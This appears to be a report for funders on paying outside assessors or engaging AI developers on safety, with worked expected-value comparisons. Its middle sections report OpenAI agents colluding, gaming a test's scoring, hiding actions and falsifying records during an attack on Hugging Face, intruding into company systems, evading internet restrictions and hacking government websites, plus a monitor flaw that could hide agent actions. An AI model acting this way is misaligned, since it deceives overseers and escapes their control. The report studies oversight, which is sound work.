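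The pressure came from governments. Senators and House Democrats demanded answers, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. X, the social network where many of the images appeared, tightened its policy in mid-January, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) reported that 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI on January 23, urging it to do more.

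Months later, in May 2026, safety advocates wrote publicly to SpaceX's investors about xAI's record, including the images. SpaceX had by then taken over xAI and was preparing to list its shares. The advocates wanted xAI to publish a safety and governance plan if it continued to develop frontier models. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED.

Officials from New York and California also objected to SpaceX's plans, but over shareholders' rights. Fortune (2026) reported that one rule they criticized lets only investors with at least 3 percent of the shares sue on the company's behalf. At the expected valuation of $1.75 trillion, 3 percent would cost $52.5 billion.

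SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC in June that SpaceX had not told investors that most of xAI's co-founders had left. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, SOC owned no SpaceX shares, so it was warning possible buyers rather than acting as a shareholder.

None of these letters is known to have changed how xAI handles safety. Legal claims have had a more visible effect. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors the mode could bring regulatory trouble, and set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about the images.

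## Agreeing safety work with a developer

A shareholder of a listed developer learns little more about its unreleased models than the public does. An outside assessor can learn much more without owning shares, if the developer agrees to give it access. A funder can pay such specialists to investigate instead of giving the money to the developer.

The developer and the assessor first agree on what the assessor will examine. The developer then gives the assessor access to the relevant models, records and staff. The assessor usually reports to the developer privately, so that the developer can correct errors and fix anything dangerous, before publishing as much as the agreement allows.

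A small review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 followed this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks to test the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

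Government bodies do similar work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then built an attack that worked about half the time.

### Who pays the assessor

METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it does accept free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, according to *METR*, its donation page on Every.org. Independent donors fund the evaluations instead. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The funder's $10 million would add about 14 percent to that, so the funder should ask what METR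 would do with the money that it can't do now. A smaller assessor might have more use for the money.

METR's free use of models makes it less independent than its refusal of payment suggests. When it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days. A funder with $10 million could pay for that much use 25 times. But OpenAI also let METR use the models ten times faster than its usual limit allowed, and switched off filters that were interfering with the work. Only OpenAI could make those changes, so even a well-funded assessor depends partly on the developer's goodwill.

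A grant for general running costs is usually better than one for assessing a particular developer, because it helps the assessor build the cash reserve it needs to refuse bad terms. A funder who owns shares in a developer has much the same conflict of interest as the AI developers' employees whose donations METR refuses, and should at least disclose it.

### Terms to settle before starting

The agreed scope limits what an assessor can find. If a developer lets an assessor study only one training run, the assessor can't tell whether a fault it finds there also appeared in ten others. The assessor should therefore choose the questions, or at least have the right to follow a finding beyond that scope and to publish a list of what it didn't examine.

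Access to the finished model is rarely enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise when a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, including whether the developer monitors every use of it. According to The Decoder, METR wants to investigate incidents by running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior.

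Staff are important because outsiders often don't know what to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots".

The two sides also need to agree how long before a release the assessor gets the model. If the tests take three weeks and repairs take four, the assessor needs the model at least seven weeks ahead so that the developer has time to fix any problems before launch.

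Agreements differ in how strongly they protect an assessor's right to publish. A developer with a veto can suppress a bad result, and one with a right to redact can remove the evidence for it. An assessor is much better protected if it may tell the public what kind of information the developer removed and whether the developer had good reason. METR did this in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) counted five redactions, suggested a better label for one, and judged that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

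An assessor that finds something urgent needs to know whom it may tell. If it can warn only the team that built the model, the warning may go no further. The agreement can name a second recipient, such as a government body or the board's safety committee, and a deadline of perhaps 48 hours. A veto over releases is hard to get, but a developer might agree not to release a model until its directors have read the assessor's findings. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee could then order a halt.

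Both sides also need conditions for leaving. The assessor should be free to stop if the developer withholds agreed access, and to explain why in public. Developers reasonably worry that assessors will take their secrets to rivals. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. In 2026, attackers still stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can fairly insist on company laptops and a waiting period before the assessor's staff may join a competitor.

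### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how Anthropic builds its models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices.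 Anthropic can't block them, but it can redact information in a few narrow categories, and METR may criticize the redactions.

METR is the only assessor with all these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Assessors in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A funder who hears that an assessor works with Anthropic should ask which tier it is in.

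On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic and the earlier test of OpenAI's monitoring.

| Arrangement | People and length | Subject | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employees may share information, with named exceptions | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticize |
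| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | The system that monitors agents | Some technical staff | Broad summary; no right to reveal redactions |

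Under the November agreement, METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it would look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, as Mowshowitz notes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's freedom to explain its own limits as essential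 to the agreement.

Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two organizations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

These agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. Von Arx says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, thinks the company wants to quietly abandon an "awkward overpromise." He knows the subject well because he was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators, but he also has a dispute with the company. *OpenAI's "independent assessment"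 doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism.

OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a reasonable defense of a first pilot. But Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

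METR's terms at Anthropic are much closer to the original promise. Their main weakness is that the team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. A funder could help by paying for more METR staff, if Anthropic agreed to admit them.

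The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but its agreement with OpenAI is voluntary, so OpenAI can withdraw from it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have given any outside assessor the power to delay a release.

### What METR learned about the attack on Hugging Face

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack shows how much a developer's cooperation can reveal, and how much an investigation still depends on it. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what OpenAI's agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood then worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

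About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI would score their test, not at stealing the answers. Many agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. Some also tried to hide what they were doing, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications. The researchers could hardly have established a motive without the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI gave them.

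The first version of the findings was much weaker. METR's original agreement covered two days, and OpenAI supplied about 285 records that it had selected. Wijk and colleagues described the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 records covering nearly all the relevant activity, had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and had significantly revised their account. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but METR had no right to a second visit, and if OpenAI had been less cooperative, the investigation would have ended with the 285 records.

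Several important subjects were outside the scope:

- the use of unauthorized message boards by agents during training since May
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13
- how training had produced this behavior, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were any good

A developer's investors and regulators would most want to know about the last of these. METR had no authority to demand fixes or to check later whether OpenAI had made them. It also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated that model.

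OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, so their admission shows that an assessor can worry about losing access as much as a paid contractor worries about losing a client.

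The amount of material was also a problem, because many records contained millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A record of 2 million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person working full time would need about 65 years to read 1,300 such records. The researchers therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, and the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

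The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its confidential records. An assessor with its own secure computers and an open model could avoid that problem, and a philanthropist could pay for both.

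### Why OpenAI paused training and shelved a model

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios linked the company's changes that month to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires extra safeguards during development for systems with "Critical" capabilities, those that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. Reuters reported on August 7 that OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. The documented causes are therefore the attack and OpenAI's own assessment of a model.

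A second pause, in September, covered other training and testing in which OpenAI's most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that got past restrictions on its internet access during a training run on September 20. The Associated Press attributed it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both explanations could be right.

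OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it found internally that the model sometimes did more than users had authorized. It acted before any public incident with that model, as a good safety process should. But outsiders can't tell how serious the test results were, or whether OpenAI would have shelved the model without the embarrassments of the previous three months.

Outside assessors may have contributed to the three decisions, but nobody has documented that they caused any of them. METR had not finished its work when OpenAI announced the first pause. Transluce is more likely to have influenced the second, because around that time it revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Such bad publicity makes it harder for a developer to carry on as before.

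Staff had a clearer effect on the public debate than on these decisions. Amodei and Altman made their pledges after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. The timing suggests that his resignation added to the pressure but doesn't show that the pledges depended on it.

There is no record of investors pressing for either pause or for the model to be shelved, though some may have raised concerns in private. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, suggests that developers' calls for caution were partly meant to win over investors before their public offerings. If so, investors influenced what developers said even if they asked for nothing. However, OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and that delay would probably displease shareholders who want to sell.

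The law had little direct influence on these decisions. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI only in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." OpenAI may have expected legal trouble sooner, but that is a guess.

### Voluntary promises and required audits

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding."

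The accord covers more companies than Anthropic's agreement with METR, but that agreement gives METR much more specific rights. A signatory could probably satisfy the accord with a narrow audit by a friendly firm. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned in September that outside audits would remain "company-controlled" until developers made their commitments firm and public. OpenAI has since published its terms, which makes it easier to hold the company to them, but it still set most of the limits itself.

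Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty should make it harder for a developer to end outside scrutiny after an unwelcome finding. It won't help with models released before then, and its value will depend on details such as who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor can examine models in internal use, and who sees the full results. An audit that checks only whether a developer has written a safety policy could satisfy the law but tell the public very little.

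The lack of common standards makes this more likely. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK AI Security Institute, says AI has no universal safety tests like those in aviation or financial services. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, is drafting best practices. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, previously led CAISI and now works for Transluce. He notes that the developers haven't asked for more oversight from CAISI. They prefer to set their own terms and choose their own assessors.

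Before 2028, a funder can pay for work on standards that auditors could later use, and for training more auditors. This may do more good than funding another assessment of a developer that already gives several outside assessors access. The people who write the standards should not depend on money from the companies that will have to meet them.

### Whether assessors make unsafe developers look safe

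Critics of these partnerships worry that working with a respected assessor improves a developer's reputation, whatever the assessor finds. The public may remember that METR works inside OpenAI but never read which questions METR had to leave out. The developer can also use the arrangement to argue against regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who sits on Apollo's board, thinks the companies' talk about safety is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's demand for action.

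Defenders reply that if assessors refuse to take part, nobody outside the company examines its models before release. METR's Frontier Risk Report is an example of what would be lost. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run without people knowing. A critic working only from public information could not have reached that conclusion with the same authority. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

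METR has also criticized a developer without losing its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other assessor. This is only one case, and Anthropic has more reason than most developers to be seen accepting criticism.

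The defenders' reply is strongest when the assessor can publish bad news and describe its own limits. It is much weaker when the developer controls publication, because outsiders can't tell whether the assessor found no problems or the developer suppressed its findings. An assessor working under that control may still find and help repair dangerous faults, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's monitoring, but it should do so quietly and not let the developer advertise the work as independent oversight.

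A funder can make its grant conditional on the assessor publishing the terms of each agreement before work begins, listing what it was not allowed to examine, and correcting the developer if it exaggerates the findings. The funder can also promise to keep paying the assessor for a year if it quits because the developer broke the terms.

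## Comparing the two routes for a particular funder

The funder with $10 million can compare the two offers by estimating how likely each is to succeed, how much good success would do, and how much of that good would happen anyway. Every number in the comparison is illustrative. The result can show the funder which facts to find out before paying, but it can't prove that one route is better.

We set the benefit of one leading developer following good practice for a year at 100 units. Such a developer might test models before its own staff use them, monitor all its agents and delay a release when safeguards fail.

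### Two sums

For the testing company, the funder multiplies five numbers:

chance of success × yearly benefit × years × additionality × share left after capability spillover

0.15 × 40 × 3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 4.86

The company has a 15 percent chance of making a product that developers use seriously. Such a product would do 40 units of good a year, because it covers only part of good practice, and would stay useful for three years. Of that good, 30 percent depends on the funder's money, and capability spillover cancels a tenth of it.

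For engagement with the developer, the sum is:

chance of access × chance of changing practice × yearly benefit × years × additionality − harm

0.5 × 0.1 × 100 × 2 × 0.4 − 1 = 3.0

The funder has a 50 percent chance of reaching managers who can make decisions. If it reaches them, there is a 10 percent chance that they adopt good practice for two years. Of that benefit, 40 percent depends on the funder, so the expected benefit is 4.0 units. The funder subtracts 1 unit because its money may speed the developer up and its name may make the developer look safer than it is.

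The testing company has the higher average result, but both routes usually fail. The product has an 85 percent chance of achieving nothing, and engagement has a 95 percent chance of changing nothing. Success would be worth 32.4 units for the company and 79 for engagement. A funder who chooses engagement also does the 1 unit of harm whether or not the developer changes.

### How easily the answer changes

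If additionality for the company falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the value of funding it drops from 4.86 to 0.81, well below that of engagement. The two routes have equal value when additionality is about 0.19. A funder who learns that four venture funds want to invest in the same round should probably assume additionality is below 0.19.

Safety companies are also finding it easier to raise money. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counts $369 million raised in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. A few large rounds make up much of these totals, so they are a poor guide to any one company's prospects, but a funder who assumed 0.3 in 2024 should re-estimate it now.

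Engagement reaches 4.86 if the chance of changing practice rises from 10 percent to about 14.7 percent:

(4.86 + 1) / (0.5 × 100 × 2 × 0.4) = 0.1465

Nobody can tell a 10 percent chance from a 15 percent chance at a particular developer, so the safety company's lead in the original calculation means very little. If the chance is below 2.5 percent, engagement does more harm than good.

The comparison also treats harm differently for the two routes. It subtracts a tenth of the company's benefit for capability spillover, so a product that fails counts as harmless. But customers may still have learned from a failed safety product how to build better agents. If that harm is 8 units whether or not the product succeeds, the company's value becomes 0.3 × (18 − 8) = 3.0, the same as engagement.

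### Which numbers have evidence behind them

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Company: chance of success | 0.15 | A guess, since most safety companies are too young to have a record |
| Company: yearly benefit | 40 | A guess |
| Company: years of benefit | 3 | A guess, though larger companies have already bought several safety companies |
| Company: additionality | 0.3 | The funder can ask who else has offered money |
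| Company: share left after spillover | 0.9 | A guess |
| Engagement: chance of access | 0.5 | The funder can ask for a meeting before buying |
| Engagement: chance of changing practice | 0.1 | Weak evidence from other industries |
| Engagement: yearly benefit | 100 | The definition of the unit |
| Engagement: years of benefit | 2 | One precedent: Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted about two and a half years |
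| Engagement: additionality | 0.4 | One experiment, with letters about climate targets, suggests about 0.25 |
| Engagement: harm | 1 | A guess |

With additionality of 0.25, engagement is worth only 1.5. However, the climate letters increased commitments by 5.3 percentage points, while the calculation gives the funder only a 2 percent chance of causing a change (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4). The lower figure is reasonable because adopting good practice is much harder for a developer than making a promise. A funder who asks for something easier should use a higher chance of success and a lower benefit.

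The company's other offers and access to the developer's managers are among the most important inputs, and they are also the easiest for a funder to check. A week of phone calls about them could do more to settle the choice than months spent refining the other estimates.

### A small venture fund

Suppose a venture fund has $10 million. Anthropic began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so even the whole fund would buy a negligible stake. If the fund's chance of access is 5 percent instead of 50, engagement is worth at most 0.4 units before deducting for harm. Backing a safety company is worth more if additionality is above about 2.5 percent. The fund can therefore be fairly confident that it should back safety companies, even though most of the inputs are guesses.

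This funder's better first step is to invest early in a company that has no other serious offer and can name a team at a frontier developer that wants its product. Investing early matters because the 54 rounds New Market Pitch counted averaged about $26.5 million, and $500,000 would be only about 2 percent of a round that size.

Even funding for the earliest stage is less scarce than it was. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, began looking for founders to start AI safety organizations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $2 million at this stage. The venture fund should ask founders whether they have applied for this money.

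The managers' share of the profits creates a conflict of interest that they should disclose, because they can gain when a company drifts into business security or is sold to a developer. They should tell founders and backers in advance how they would vote on such a sale. They should also disclose any shares they personally own in developers.

After a year, the fund should check whether a team at a frontier developer is using the product in its normal work, and what that team has fixed as a result. If no such team is using it, the fund should make no further investment, even if the company earns revenue from banks and retailers. The fund should also stop if the share of the company's staff working on severe risks falls below a level agreed at the start. In the discussion of *AI Safety Needs Startups*, one defender of safety companies concedes that these companies have a very bad record of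 sticking to their original purpose.

### A large foundation

A foundation doesn't need a financial return, so it can compare equity with an ordinary grant. Hillebrandt and Halstead, in *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing*, conclude that a donation can do ten times as much good as an impact investment. They were not writing about AI safety companies, so the foundation shouldn't rely on that ratio, but for every investment it should ask whether a grant of the same size would do more good.

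Its better first step is to pay an independent assessor that a developer has already agreed to admit. This is engagement without a stake. If the chance of access rises to 0.8 and the harm falls to 0.5, because the developer gets no money but may still look safer, the value is

0.8 × 0.1 × 100 × 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 5.9

This is more than either of the original offers, but it depends on the assessor needing the money. If additionality is only 0.2, the value falls to 2.7. A foundation might therefore do better with a small assessor that has an agreement and too few staff than with one like METR, which has just raised $71 million.

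A funder can also pay for access with a prize. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another under independent supervision. Inspectors would look for dangers that arise before release, such as a model escaping from its test environment. A funder who pays only after an inspection loses little if developers refuse. However, developers worth more than a trillion dollars won't agree to inspections for the money, so the prize is more likely to motivate the people who organize them.

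The foundation should disclose where its money comes from, including any it expects to receive later. Coefficient gets most of its money from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and one of the two expected main channels for donations from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. According to WFTV, many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Until then, the size of their future gifts depends on the share price, so a foundation that hopes to receive them has a reason to avoid bad news about the company.

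Some foundations avoid the problem. According to Manifund, Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and it expects to raise around $100 million for AI safety in 2026.

After a year, the foundation should look for a specific change that the developer made because of the assessor's work and that the assessor has verified. The foundation should stop paying for work at that developer if the developer withdraws agreed access or blocks a finding for reasons other than security or confidentiality. The assessor can keep the rest of the grant for work elsewhere.

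### A pension fund that owns the developers through an index

A pension fund that invests through an index doesn't choose which developers to own. New York City's pension funds, which managed $330 billion at the end of August 2026, had about $7 million in Anthropic before it went public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports that the holding would grow because the city tracks the Russell 3000 index, which was due to include the company. A spokesperson said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors."

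The pension fund's ownership does no extra harm, because it would hold the shares whether or not it tried to change the developer. With no harm to deduct, engagement is worth 4.0 units instead of 3.0. Suppose the trustees spend $200,000 on staff time and have only a 1 percent chance of changing practice. Engagement is then worth 0.4 units, or 2 units per $1 million spent. Investing in the testing company gives about 0.5 units per $1 million, or about 1 if the investor eventually gets half the money back. A small testing company would also be an impractical investment for a large pension fund.

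The better first step is therefore a joint letter with other index investors that makes one specific request with a deadline. New York's comptroller, Mark Levine, made a much harder request when he urged Dario Amodei to pause the listing until Anthropic had dealt with safety and security concerns. Levine pointed out that Amodei had called for caution about the pace of AI development. Anthropic went ahead with the listing.

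Levine had little leverage because the shares were in heavy demand and his funds were going to buy them automatically. A fund in that position can't credibly threaten not to buy. It can offer its votes, which matter most at companies without founder control, so Amazon and Microsoft are the best ones to write to first.

The pension fund should disclose to its members that it profits when developers grow. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that some of the largest public plans were about to share in the AI boom. Trustees might put less pressure on a developer whose shares are doing well. If they request a delay that costs members money, they should explain why they think it serves members over several decades. When an elected official such as Levine signs the letter, members should also consider that the official benefits from the publicity even if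 the company does nothing.

After a year, the trustees should check whether the company has published what they asked for, and whether similar companies that got no letter did the same. If two requests in a row produce nothing, they should stop sending private letters and vote against the directors responsible. They can stop engaging without selling the shares, and put the staff time into supporting laws that apply to every developer in the index.

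### When a safety company gives an investor something to offer

A developer can easily deflect an investor who talks about safety in general. An investor who also owns part of a monitoring company can make a precise request, such as asking the developer to run the company's product on its coding agents for three months and report how many serious problems it found. The monitoring company's engineers can tell the investor whether the developer's answer makes sense. The investor may also be able to introduce the company to a team that would otherwise have ignored it.

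If this raises the product's chance of success from 0.15 to 0.18, the company is worth 5.83. If it raises the chance of changing the developer's practice from 0.10 to 0.13, engagement is worth 4.2. The total is about 10, compared with 7.86 for the two routes separately. But if the change in practice is using the product, the investor has counted the same improvement twice. Two full investments would also cost $20 million. A funder with $10 million could put nearly all of it into the company and buy just enough of a listed developer's shares to file a shareholder proposal.

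An investor that owns stakes in both a safety company and a developer has a conflict of interest, because it profits if the developer buys the safety company's product. The developer's managers may reasonably treat a safety request from this investor as a sales pitch, or they might buy the product to please a shareholder and never use it properly. To reduce this problem, the investor can disclose its stake in the safety company and request a result, such as monitoring of every internal agent, while leaving the developer free to choose another supplier.

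Confidential information is harder to handle. Suppose a testing company finds a serious fault in an unreleased model and tells its own board, where the investor has a seat. If the investor also owns shares in the model's developer, which is publicly traded, and sells them before the news is public, that could be illegal insider trading. Even if the investor doesn't trade, the developer may be reluctant to share secrets with the testing company, especially if the investor also owns part of a rival. The investor should either give up the board seat or let an independent manager control the shares without seeing the testing company's information.

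### When a stake in a developer affects the choice of assessors

Suppose a foundation owns $500 million of a developer's shares and gives $5 million to an organization that assesses the developer. A report that lowers the share price by 2 percent costs the foundation $10 million, twice the size of the grant. This financial interest can lead the foundation to see the developer's harshest critics as unreasonable and gentler ones as more deserving of money, even if it never threatens the assessor.

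*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is a problem even when everyone behaves well. It compares the situation to a drug company paying the institute that tests its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute is less able to say that a drug doesn't work. The argument is sound as a warning, but a funder can't use it to judge how much any particular assessor has held back.

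Tallinn's giving shows why that is hard to judge. Besides investing in Anthropic, he is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates twelve AI companies on their safety practices, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has downgraded it three times, to the equivalent of about 1.7 out of 5. The downgrades are good evidence that Tallinn's money doesn't prevent criticism, but they don't rule out bias in the ranking, because the other companies could have deserved higher scores. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its rating methods, which might worry a reader more than Tallinn's money does.

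Coefficient has a less direct conflict of interest. Manifund reports that Coefficient has granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. A Redwood researcher helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Coefficient may later receive donations from people who own OpenAI shares. There is no sign that this conflict affected the investigation. The Next Web argues more broadly that donations from founders, employees and company budgets all come from the same handful of companies.

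In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it will donate any shares it receives from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that supplies mosquito nets. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, will keep a financial interest in the companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says this is meant to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent.

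This is a stronger protection than a promise to give away the profits later, because Coefficient has nothing to gain by waiting for a higher price. But giving away the shares normally means giving away the votes, so a funder who wants influence must get it through a separate contract. The rule also covers only the companies Coefficient invests in, not its main donors' other holdings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI.

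Chen also asks what would happen to safety funding if frontier developers lost perhaps 80 percent of their value. An assessor could lose its donors and its paying clients at once. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because AI would then be advancing more slowly and safety work would be less urgent. That may be true of research on future systems, but existing models would still need testing.

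Assessors can reduce these conflicts themselves. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. It also seems to have tightened its rules on donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its head, Barnes, described it as open to gifts from developers' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up no more than half of its funding. It now refuses all gifts from developers' employees. Epoch AI's *Support us* offers a simpler model for organizations that do take such money. It lists the research group's work for clients, including Anthropic, xAI and an investment arm of Sequoia, so readers can see who might have an interest in the group's findings.

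A funder who already owns a developer's shares can let someone without any choose which assessors to support. A funder who owns none can offer assessors unusually independent support. Coefficient Giving says that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another funder can allow them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. If the other funder has no stake in AI, its dollar makes the assessor less dependent on the industry as well as on the assessor's largest donor. The funder would lose that advantage by buying the developer's shares.
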